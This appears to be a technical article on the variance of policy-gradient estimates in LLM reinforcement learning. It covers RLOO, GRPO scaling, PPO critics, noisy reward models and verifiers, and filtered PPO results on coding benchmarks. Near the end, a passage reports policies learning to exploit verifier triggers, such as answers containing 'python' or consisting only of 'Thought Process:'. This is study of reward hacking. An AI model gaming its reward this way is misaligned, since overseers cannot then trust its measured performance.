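The true gradient is 0.16, so this group's estimate is too high. The estimate varies between groups, and the next table summarises all the values for three group sizes.

| Completions per prompt | RLOO variance | Variance with the true mean as baseline | RLOO signal-to-noise ratio | Groups without signal |
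|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0544 | 0.0288 | 0.47 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.0187 | 0.0144 | 1.37 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.0081 | 0.0072 | 3.15 | 17% |

Increasing the number of completions per prompt from two to eight multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 6.7. Averaging alone would multiply it by four, and the rest of the gain comes from a better baseline. With two completions, the ratio is barely higher than 0.44, which is the ratio for one completion when the baseline is the true mean.

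The last column shows how often all answers in a group are right or all are wrong, which happens with probability $0.2^K + 0.8^K$. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. These groups don't bias the estimate, because the mixed groups give values that are too large on average and make up for them. With four completions, 59 per cent of groups are mixed and give 0.27 on average, so the average over all groups is 0.59 times 0.27, which is the true 0.16. The uniform groups do add variance, since the estimate jumps between zero and values that are too large. Exact ties are typical of pass-or-fail rewards, whereas a learned reward model almost never gives two different completions the same score.

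### Where the assumption fails

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact variance without assuming independence. For a single prompt with true gradient $g$, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}) = \frac{a}{K} + \frac{c}{K(K-1)}, \qquad c = \text{Var}(r)\,v + \lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the variance of one completion's estimate with the true mean reward as baseline. (A batch of several prompts adds a term for the differences between prompts, which a larger $K$ doesn't reduce.) The formula follows from splitting the baseline into the true mean and an error. The true mean leaves the first term. The error of each baseline multiplies a score vector that averages zero, so it adds noise without bias, and this noise is the second term.

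The rule of $K-1$ is exact when $a=c$. In the two-answer example, $a=0.0576$ and $c=0.0512$, so eight completions are equivalent to 7.1. The independence formula is much less accurate here, predicting a variance of 0.0256 at $K=2$, less than half the true value. It underestimates the variance because a right answer has both a higher reward and a longer score vector than a wrong one.

When a prompt is hard, estimating the baseline from the other completions adds almost no noise. If the policy is right only 1 per cent of the time, eight completions with RLOO reduce the variance as much as 7.98 completions would with the true mean as baseline, because the mean reward is so close to zero that even a poor estimate of it is good enough. At the other extreme, when the policy chooses between two equally likely answers, using the true mean removes all of the noise and $a$ is zero. RLOO with two completions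 then gives 0 when the answers agree and 0.5 when they differ, while the true gradient is 0.25. In this case, a single completion with the true mean as baseline gives a less noisy gradient than RLOO with any number of completions.

Long completions follow the simple rule more closely. Adding the 100 irrelevant tokens from the previous section to the two-answer example raises $a$ to 2.62 and $c$ to 2.61. Eight completions then reduce the variance as much as 7.00 would under the simple rule. However, the signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.07, and raising it to one takes about 103 completions of the same prompt.

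Zhou and colleagues prove a less detailed version of this result for rewards with a fixed range. They show that the leading term of the variance equals that of the true-mean baseline and that the remainder shrinks as $1/K^2$. They consider the remainder negligible at 64 completions per prompt, the number used in the official implementation of DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO. In the two-answer example, the remainder makes up 47 per cent of the variance at $K=2$, 11 per cent at $K=8$ and about 1 per cent at $K=64$.

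Titsias and Shi prove that, with the same number of completions, RLOO never has lower variance than using the true mean reward as the baseline. But the true mean isn't always the best baseline. The constant baseline that minimizes variance is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its score vector. In the two-answer example, this baseline is 0.8 instead of the true mean of 0.2, and it would remove all of the noise. Titsias and Shi beat the true mean on a toy problem with 200 binary variables, but their method needs the derivative of the reward with respect to the sampled output, which is not readily available for text.

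### GRPO's centring

GRPO modifies the leave-one-out estimate in two ways. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, write its advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The numerator subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the completion's own reward. As the second form of RLOO above shows, $r_i - \bar r$ is $(K-1)/K$ times the RLOO advantage. The gradient therefore keeps its direction but shrinks by half at $K=2$ and by an eighth at $K=8$. This is technically a bias, but it is harmless when every prompt has the same $K$, because a higher learning rate undoes it. If some prompts had more completions than others, those with fewer would get less weight.

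Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compare the variance of RLOO with that of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their rewards are 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the reward spread is $4p(1-p)$ at a success rate of $p$. They obtain

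$$\text{RLOO: } \frac{4p(1-p)\,\sigma_Z^2}{K-1}, \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{(K-1)\,4p(1-p)\,\sigma_Z^2}{K^2}.$$

Dr. GRPO scales the gradient by $(K-1)/K$, which scales its variance by $((K-1)/K)^2$ and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged.

To make the calculation in these propositions tractable, Nguyen and colleagues replace each completion's score vector, averaged over its tokens, with the vector's length, and $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of that length. If all the vectors had the same length but pointed in different directions, $\sigma_Z^2$ would be zero even though the real gradient would be noisy. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing how the variance depends on $K$ and $p$ than for estimating its size.

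The dependence on $p$ also relies on the assumption that these lengths are uncorrelated with the rewards, which Nguyen and colleagues support with a statistical test. This assumption fails badly in the two-answer example without the irrelevant tokens. The formula implies more noise at a success rate of 0.5 than at 0.2, but with eight completions the actual variances are 0.0022 at 0.5 and 0.0081 at 0.2. With the 100 irrelevant tokens added, the variances become 0.57 and 0.37, close to the ratio the formula predicts.

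### GRPO's scaling

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. The next table shows what each method computes from a group of four in the two-answer example.

| Right answers in the group | Probability | RLOO | Group mean subtracted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 41.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 43.5% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

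With very large groups, the standard deviation would approach its true value of 0.4, and GRPO's average would approach $0.16/0.4 = 0.4$. With four completions, GRPO's average is 0.27 because the standard deviation is computed from the same few rewards that it divides. Dividing by the standard deviation barely changes the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 1.42 for GRPO and 1.37 for RLOO.

For a single prompt with a single parameter, scaling only changes the length of the step. In a batch, it changes how much each prompt counts. With large groups and pass-or-fail rewards, each prompt's gradient is divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always passes gain weight. The result is the gradient of a different objective, since

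$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

Zhou and colleagues credit Davis and Recht (2025) with proving that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the expected reward.

The reweighting is much weaker at realistic group sizes than in the limit of large $K$. In that limit, a prompt with a success rate of 1 per cent gets five times the weight of one with a success rate of 50 per cent. With eight completions in the two-answer example, it gets only 1.4 times the weight, because nearly every mixed group for the hard prompt contains exactly one right answer, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.33 instead of the true 0.1. Raising $K$ in GRPO therefore shifts the balance between easy and hard prompts as well as reducing noise, so it is harder to attribute a change in results to lower variance.

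*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which analyzes GRPO on uncertain outcomes, reaches the same general conclusion about the two steps. It finds that subtracting the group mean keeps the expected advantage proportional to the true one, while dividing by the standard deviation biases it in a way that depends on the policy.

With a learned reward model, the scaling also removes the size of the differences between scores. Three completions scored 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 receive advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as three scored 0, 0.5 and 1, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. A group whose scores differ only because of the reward model's errors can therefore change the policy as much as a group with real differences in quality.

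Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, 2026) find another bias by looking only at mixed groups, the ones that contribute to the update. A hard prompt produces a mixed group only when at least one completion succeeds, so the mean of such a group overstates the success rate. In the two-answer example with four completions, the group mean averages 0.34 instead of 0.2. They conclude that training gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts and penalises wrong answers on easy prompts too lightly. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. Their remedy, adjusting each prompt's weight according to its estimated difficulty, improved GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

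The baseline is biased within mixed groups but, as Yang and colleagues say, unbiased over all groups. A group without signal contributes zero, so leaving it out of the average makes the expected gradient longer without changing its direction. The missing credit for right answers has a simpler cause, which is that the mean includes each answer's own reward. In groups of four, this multiplies the advantage by three-quarters. That almost exactly matches the example, where a right answer in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.60 instead of 0.80. With the leave-one-out baseline, the average is 0.81. The improvement on the benchmarks may therefore come from training harder on difficult prompts rather than from correcting a faulty estimate.

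### When PPO keeps its critic

PPO can also draw several completions per prompt and still take its baseline from the critic. It computes a batch's advantages with a critic trained on earlier batches, so the $K$ completions still provide independent estimates for a given prompt, policy and critic. At the first gradient step, the variance within a prompt therefore falls as $1/K$. No $K-1$ appears because PPO does not use the batch's completions to estimate the baseline.

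This result follows from independence alone, which holds only approximately in common implementations. Rescaling advantages over the whole batch makes each advantage depend slightly on all the others. After the first gradient step, the policy has also changed in response to some of the same completions.

Averaging doesn't make up for a poor critic. Take $\lambda=1$ and suppose that the critic's prediction differs from the prompt's mean reward by $e$ at every token. Under the same independence assumption as before, the variance is

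$$\frac{\big(\text{Var}(r)+e^2\big)\,v}{K}.$$

If the error is as large as the standard deviation of the reward, the variance doubles at every $K$.

Several completions per prompt also change what the critic learns from. The critic trains on squared error, and its prediction before the first token has the same input for all $K$ completions. For that prediction $V$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}(V-r_i)^2 = K\,(V-\bar r)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)^2,$$

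and the last sum doesn't depend on $V$. Training on $K$ separate outcomes is therefore equivalent to training on their mean, which has only $1/K$ of the variance. In the two-answer example, a single outcome is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 around the correct prediction of 0.2. The mean of eight outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.14. This argument covers only the first prediction. Once the completions diverge, the critic sees different texts with one outcome each.

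These better targets may make the critic a better baseline, but this is a conjecture. PPO uses the critic's predictions for a batch before training the critic on that batch, so the new outcomes can only improve predictions for later batches, which mostly contain other prompts. The benefit therefore depends on how well the critic generalises across prompts, and if the total number of completions is fixed, a larger $K$ gives the critic fewer prompts to train on. The variance results above don't show whether the conjecture is true, because Zhou and colleagues compare GRPO with an ideal critic that predicts the true mean reward exactly, and Gong and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues analyse estimators that have no critic.

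## What does an unreliable reward add to the noise?

The variance formulas so far assume that every completion receives the correct reward, but reward models and automatic checkers make mistakes. Reward noise is the difference between the score a completion receives and the correct score. Whether sampling more completions per prompt averages out this noise depends on the kind of error.

### Three kinds of error

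Some scorers have random scoring error, meaning they can give the same completion a different score each time. For example, a language model judge that samples its verdict may rate a completion 7 once and 5 the next time.

A trained reward model always gives the same completion the same score, so its error on that completion is fixed. The error can still vary unpredictably between completions because the model was trained on a limited number of human choices.

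A reward model can also overrate a trait, such as length or a confident tone. The error is then predictable from that trait, which the policy can change.

If a completion receives $r + e$ instead of $r$, the expected gradient gains a term, $\mathbb{E}[e\,s]$, where $s$ is the score vector. If the error is random and averages zero for every completion, this term is zero, so the error adds variance but no bias. If the reward model overrates completions with a particular trait, the term is the gradient of the average error, and the policy learns to increase that trait.

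Fixed errors lie in between. Suppose the policy chooses among $M$ equally likely completions whose errors are independent with variance $\tau^2$. The mean squared length of the extra term is then $\tau^2 v/M$, where $v$ is again the mean squared length of the score vector. Long answers have so many possible wordings that this value is tiny, and the errors average out over completions almost as if the model drew new errors each time. But if the policy has narrowed to ten likely completions, further samples repeat the same ten errors. Similar completions also tend to get similar errors, which makes the effective $M$ smaller than the number of wordings.

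### Random error in the variance formula

Under the earlier assumption that rewards are independent of score vectors, random error of variance $\tau^2$ changes RLOO's variance to

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}) = \frac{\big(\text{Var}(r)+\tau^2\big)\,v}{K-1}.$$

If the error has the same variance as the true rewards, the numerator doubles, so $K-1$ must also double to keep the same precision. For example, nine completions are needed to match the precision of five with a perfect scorer. The error adds $\tau^2 v$ to both numerators in Gong and colleagues' formula, so the added term, $\tau^2 v/(K-1)$, is exact even when the rewards depend on the score vectors.

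Scoring each completion $m$ times and averaging the scores divides the error variance $\tau^2$ by $m$. When $\tau^2$ equals $\text{Var}(r)$, scoring five completions twice gives a variance of $0.375\,\text{Var}(r)\,v$, whereas scoring ten completions once gives $0.22\,\text{Var}(r)\,v$. For the same number of scorings, new completions reduce the variance more because they also average out the rest of the noise. Repeated scoring is worthwhile only when generating a completion takes much more compute than scoring it. For large $K$, the best number of scorings per completion is about $\sqrt{\tau^2 c_y/(\text{Var}(r)\,c_r)}$, where $c_y$ is the compute needed to generate a completion and $c_r$ the compute needed to score it once. If the two variances are equal and generating takes four times as much compute as scoring, the best number is two.

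Scoring the same completion repeatedly doesn't help with a deterministic reward model. Asking several different judges can help, but less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable verifiers, cites a measurement in which nine judges provided only about two votes' worth of information. The survey also reviews two studies of pooling judges' verdicts, but neither tested pooling inside reinforcement learning.

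Ahmadian and colleagues tested the effect of random reward error by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the reward model's output. They compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several completions and trains only on the one with the highest reward. The true training reward dropped for both methods, but at standard deviations of 3 and 5 it dropped far more for RAFT. They present these results only as training curves.

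A case with two completions whose true rewards differ by one point suggests why. If the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the better completion scores higher 76 per cent of the time. This falls to 59 per cent at a standard deviation of 3 and 56 per cent at 5. At these three noise levels, RAFT's average step towards the better completion shrinks to 52, 19 and 11 per cent of its noise-free length. RLOO's average step doesn't shrink, because RLOO uses the size of the reward difference, and the noise in that difference averages zero.

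Reward noise still increases RLOO's variance. Rewards from the trained policies on a dialogue dataset had a variance of about 3. If most of that variance is within prompts, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25) would require about nine times as many completions for the same precision. The experiment compares two ways of using completions and doesn't show how much a larger $K$ would have helped.

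### Disagreement between reward models

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, estimated the size of fixed errors by training ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs. To save computation, they used one Gemma-2B language model for all ten. They partly trained it with a single output layer, then froze it, added nine more output layers and trained all ten output layers.

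The ten reward models disagreed considerably. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of their scores for the same preferred answer ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in each set. A baseline removes any constant added to every score, so some of this disagreement could have had no effect on the gradient. But the models also disagreed about the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, which does affect it. Errors in the language model they share don't show up as disagreement, so the total error may be larger. The error probably also varies with the score, since reward models seem to be more reliable at extreme scores.

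They then trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens, with four runs for each of the ten reward models. Scored by a larger reward model, the original GPT-2 averaged 0.19 and the 40 trained policies averaged 0.34, with a variance of 0.06 between policies. A second set of 40 runs used a stronger KL penalty wherever the ten models disagreed. This lowered the variance to 0.012 but also lowered the average to 0.22.

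Banerjee and Gopalan describe the second, more cautious method as less risky, and prove for a simplified version that it is less likely to end up worse than the original model. The experiment doesn't clearly support this. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, about 27 per cent of the ordinary PPO policies would score below the original GPT-2, compared with 39 per cent of the cautious ones. The cautious policies' scores vary less, but their average improvement is also much smaller.

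### Errors that the policy can learn

We can extend the earlier two-answer example, in which the policy is right with probability 0.2, by having the policy also choose a long or short explanation with equal probability. The length has its own parameter and doesn't affect correctness, so the true gradient is 0.16 for the answer and 0 for the length. If the reward model gives long explanations an extra 0.5 points, the expected gradient is still 0.16 for the answer but becomes 0.125 for the length, which puts it 38 degrees away from the true direction.

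Sampling more completions does not reduce this angle. With few completions, noise hides the effect of the length bonus in many individual updates, but the effect still accumulates over training. With many completions, almost every update makes explanations longer. The signal-to-noise ratio still improves as completions are added, because its numerator includes the bias.

### Wrong verdicts on a pass-or-fail reward

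A verifier is a program or model that checks a completion and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Suppose it rejects right answers at rate $a$ and accepts wrong answers at rate $b$ (new uses of these letters). If $r$ is the correct verdict and $\tilde r$ the one the verifier gives, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid y] = b + (1-a-b)\,r(x,y).$$

The constant $b$ multiplies the average score vector, which is zero, so the expected gradient is $(1-a-b)$ times the true one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

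With $a=b=0.1$, the factor is 0.8, so the gradient in the original two-answer example falls from 0.16 to 0.128. The verifier passes 26 per cent of completions instead of 20 per cent, which raises the reward variance from 0.16 to 0.19. With eight completions, RLOO's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 3.15 to 2.26, and recovering the lost precision takes 11 completions. With the 100 irrelevant tokens from earlier, it takes about 14.

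Verifiers with the same value of $1-a-b$ can require very different increases in $K-1$. Each verifier below has $1-a-b = 0.8$. The table shows how many times larger $K-1$ must be than with a perfect verifier, assuming rewards are independent of score vectors.

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Policy right 1% of the time | Right 20% | Right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
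| 10% | 10% | 15 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0% | 20% | 26 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Accepting wrong answers is especially harmful on hard prompts. If the policy is right 1 per cent of the time and the verifier accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers, 95 per cent of the answers it accepts are wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how such errors affect GRPO over a whole training run. The policy improves if the factor $1-a-b$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. At zero, a larger sample doesn't help because the verdicts contain no information. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. Gupta and Joshi report that, with a factor of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with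 20.8 without errors.

Rad and colleagues also predict that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the factor is positive. This prediction assumes there is no KL penalty, but RLHF normally has one. A factor of 0.8 shrinks the reward's gradient but not the penalty's, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by a quarter. Without rescaled advantages, the policy would stay closer to its starting point even after unlimited training.

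The result changes when the error rates vary. If they differ only between prompts, each prompt's expected gradient changes in weight but not direction, unless $a+b$ exceeds one, which reverses it. If they differ between equally correct answers to the same prompt, the expected gradient also changes direction. For example, a verifier that often rejects correct answers written as decimals trains the policy to write fractions.

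Real verifiers have substantial error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a factor of 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, for a factor of 0.50. Verifiers also tend to fail on several completions of the same prompt together. One study found a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight completions, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a verifier rejects every right answer in a group, sampling more answers in the same format gives the policy nothing to learn from.

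### Correcting for wrong verdicts

If both error rates are known, Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces each verdict with $(\tilde r-b)/(1-a-b)$, which equals the right reward on average. With the leave-one-out baseline they use, the $b$ in the numerator cancels, so the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by $1-a-b$. This restores the gradient's length but doesn't improve its signal-to-noise ratio. Their forward correction needs only $a$. It multiplies the score vector by $a$ for an accepted completion and by $a-1$ for a rejected one, which is the same as using $1-a$ as the baseline for every prompt.

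They tested the backward and forward corrections with error rates that depended on an answer's format. The simulated verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. It rejected 5 per cent of right answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 20.3 per cent on six maths benchmarks before training. After training with this verifier, it averaged 17.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO, 31.2 per cent with the backward correction and 31.9 per cent with the forward correction.

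Both corrections leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation and change the size of the steps relative to the KL penalty. These changes are more likely causes of the gains. Removing a bias in the verdicts can't explain the gains, because neither correction changes the direction of a prompt's expected policy gradient. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a similar correction and finds that it is exact without dividing by the standard deviation and only approximate with it.

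With a real rule-based checker, the gains were smaller. Cai and colleagues estimated $a$ during training by asking a small language model to recheck some of the rejected answers. The forward correction then improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. For all four models, using the small language model as the only verifier gave worse results than using the rules.

### How much noise training tolerates

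Several studies find that training tolerates a surprising number of wrong verdicts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, PPO trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the verdicts reversed on 40 per cent of questions, which multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 2\times0.4 = 0.2$. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without reversals. At 50 per cent the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. A Llama model, however, collapsed at 30 per cent, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Each reversal affected all completions of a question, so averaging out the reversals takes more questions. Sampling more completions of a reversed question would only have measured its reversed gradient more accurately.

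*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of error rates on programming tasks. The best average unit-test reward during training was 0.892 with 5 per cent errors of both kinds, 0.869 with 30 per cent and 0.781 with 50 per cent. At 50 per cent the verdicts contain no information, so 0.781 is roughly what training reached without a useful verifier. Compared with that baseline, training with 30 per cent errors kept most of the benefit. Nearly every combination was run only once, and some noisier runs scored higher than cleaner ones, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

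According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found that reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every verdict in up to 15 per cent of groups lowered them by less than 2. GRPO's scaling may explain this. If all eight completions in a group are right, reversing all eight verdicts still gives zero advantages. But if each verdict has an independent 10 per cent chance of being reversed, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will be, and if exactly one is, that right answer gets an advantage of −2.6. *VIMPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, found that reversing 25 per cent of rewards harmed both its own method and GRPO.

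Wrong reference answers can do less harm than reversed verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) randomly altered the reference answers to maths problems and still got good results with 60 per cent of them wrong. With 90 per cent wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. Reversing 60 per cent of verdicts would multiply the average gradient by −0.2, which reverses its direction. A randomly altered reference answer rarely matches anything the policy writes, so usually every completion fails and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. With 60 per cent of reference answers wrong, the average gradient is therefore multiplied by about 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models tolerated up to 70 per cent wrong labels in maths and science, but that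 Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50 per cent.

Wrong reference answers do more damage when the policy is likely to produce them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16.4 per cent of the labels were correct in a dataset supposedly made up entirely of wrong answers written by a Qwen model. They removed the correct labels and trained the same model on the rest, with 16 completions per prompt. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean labels on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on the other benchmarks. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels to 9.8 points with all labels wrong. With 50 per cent wrong labels, the forward correction and several GRPO variants did no better than plain GRPO.

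They found that ordinary human mistakes did similar harm. Of 600 sampled database questions, 372 had faulty reference queries. Training on the original queries gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on corrected versions.

Evidence that noise is harmless also depends heavily on Qwen models, which appear in 44 of the 46 training studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed. In one of these studies, random rewards improved a Qwen maths model by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, high accuracy after noisy training doesn't show that the model learned from the correct verdicts.

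The worst failures come from errors that the policy can learn to trigger. In a controlled arithmetic task, a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced real accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. In another experiment, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened with a generic reasoning phrase, and 94 per cent of completions eventually consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

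The policy has to produce such a trigger by chance before training can reinforce it, and sampling more completions makes that more likely. A phrase that appears in 1 per cent of completions appears at least once in about 8 per cent of groups of eight and 47 per cent of groups of 64.

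## How much of the gap between methods closes when PPO samples five completions per prompt?

A method that samples several completions per prompt can look better than PPO partly because PPO sampled only one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* by also running plain PPO with five completions per prompt. On three programming benchmarks, this closed 44 to 59 per cent of the gap between PPO with one completion and one version of their own method, and 78 to 96 per cent of the gap between PPO with one completion and BOND, a competing method. The benchmarks are small, so these percentages are very uncertain.

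### Reward errors at middling scores

The method itself targets reward errors. Zhang and Shen (2024) explain the observation behind it in *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation*, an earlier version of the study. Tests show whether generated code works, so the reward model's scores can be compared with actual correctness. Zhang and Shen sampled ten completions for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. They grouped completions with similar scores and plotted each group's average correctness against its score. They did this ten times with fresh completions. The ten curves agreed closely at scores above 0.8 but varied more at middling scores. The pattern was similar on two other programming datasets and two maths datasets.

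Their explanation is that some completions are easy to judge, because they match a known solution or contain an obvious error, while an unusual approach is harder to assess. But extreme scores can be wrong too. For example, on a task to convert a fraction to a decimal, the reward model gave a high score to a program that mixed two correct approaches and misplaced a bracket, and a low score to a working program that packed several steps into one line.

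Some of the spread at middling scores would appear even with a well-calibrated reward model. The reward model is deterministic, so the ten curves differ only because the completions differ. If half the completions with a certain score are correct, the average correctness of 50 of them has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 3 points if 95 per cent are correct. A wide spread may therefore mean that a middling score correctly indicates even odds, though such a score is still little help in predicting whether a particular completion is correct.

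### Filtering by rank

PF-PPO (policy filtration for PPO) samples several completions per prompt, ranks them by score and passes only some to PPO. Each filter selects completions at random, with probabilities that depend on their rank. For five completions, these probabilities are as follows.

| Filter | Best completion | Each of the middle three | Worst completion | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
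| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.886 |
| Best only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.454 |
| Best plus random | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.922 |
| Best plus worst | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.952 |

PPO then treats the selected completions as if the policy had produced them directly. This is an approximation, since a completion's chance of selection also depends on the scores of the other four.

Zhang and Shen used R-squared, shown in the last column, to choose between filters. They grouped the selected completions by score and fitted a straight line that predicts a group's average correctness from its average score. R-squared is the share of the variance in correctness that the line explains. They could calculate it from the supervised model's completions, before any compute-heavy PPO training. The filters ranked in the same order with policies from the middle and the end of a PPO run.

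R-squared is an imperfect measure of reliability because it also rises when the scores are more spread out. Suppose five completions score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their true quality equals the score plus a random error with a variance of 0.5 at every score. R-squared is then 0.80 without a filter, 0.81 with best plus random and 0.89 with best plus worst. These three options rank in the same order as in the table, even though this reward model is equally reliable at every score. Best only leaves no differences within a prompt, so its R-squared depends entirely on differences between prompts.

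### PPO-S and PPO-M

PPO-S is standard PPO with one completion per prompt. PPO-M samples five and trains on all of them. The filtered method also samples five but trains on an average of two. Zhang and Shen included PPO-M to separate the effect of sampling several completions from the effect of filtering them. They liken PPO-M to GRPO, but PPO-M keeps PPO's critic.

The next table shows how much computation one iteration takes. Here $n$ is the number of prompts in the training set and $m$ is the number of times PPO uses each completion, which was about three.

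| Per iteration | PPO-S | PPO-M | Filtered PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | $5n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Completions per prompt | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Completions generated and scored | $5n$ | $5n$ | $5n$ |
| Training passes through the policy | $5nm$ | $5nm$ | $2nm$ |
| Training passes through the critic | $5nm$ | $5nm$ | $2nm$ |

PPO-S and PPO-M therefore train on the same number of completions. Since the training set has only $n$ prompts, PPO-S also returns to each prompt about five times per iteration. The difference is that PPO-M is more likely to have several completions of the same prompt in one batch or in neighbouring batches. With the total number of completions fixed, averaging alone doesn't favour using fewer prompts, so a gain from this grouping would need another explanation, such as a better-trained critic.

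All methods started from the same 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Zhang and Shen fine-tuned it on about 130,000 examples. They trained the reward model on pairs of completions for 7,000 prompts and ran PPO on 3,000 prompts. The third benchmark was a set of 160 harder problems they collected from LeetCode programming contests. For that benchmark, they trained on 1,000 other LeetCode problems and also used 400 of these to create pairs for a separate reward model.

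### Pass rates and the share of the gap closed

The pass rate is the percentage of problems for which the model's program passes the tests.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.7 | 23.0 |
| BOND | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO-S | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO-M | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Filtered PPO, best only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
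| Filtered PPO, best plus random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Filtered PPO, best plus worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected completions without a separate reward model. BOND trains the policy to imitate the distribution it would get by sampling several completions and keeping the best.

On HumanEval, PPO-M gains 2.1 points over PPO-S, and the best-plus-random filter gains 4.8. Training on all five completions therefore closes $2.1/4.8$, or 44 per cent, of the gap. The same calculation gives the other shares.

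| Gap between PPO-S and | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plus random | 44% | 57% | 59% |
| Best plus worst | 49% | 50% | 88% |
| BOND | 78% | 86% | 96% |

With five completions per prompt, BOND's lead over PPO shrinks from 1.4–4.8 points to 0.2–0.6, which is about one problem or less on each benchmark. PPO-S is 0.3 points behind DPO on HumanEval, 0.1 ahead on MBPP and 2.2 ahead on LeetCode, while PPO-M is ahead by 1.8, 1.3 and 6.8 points. A researcher who ran only PPO-S would have concluded that PPO and DPO perform about equally well on the two easier benchmarks. Comparisons between methods are less controlled than the one between PPO-S and PPO-M, because the methods use different prompts and amounts of computation. For example, DPO trained on the reward model's preference pairs, and BOND went through four rounds of training.

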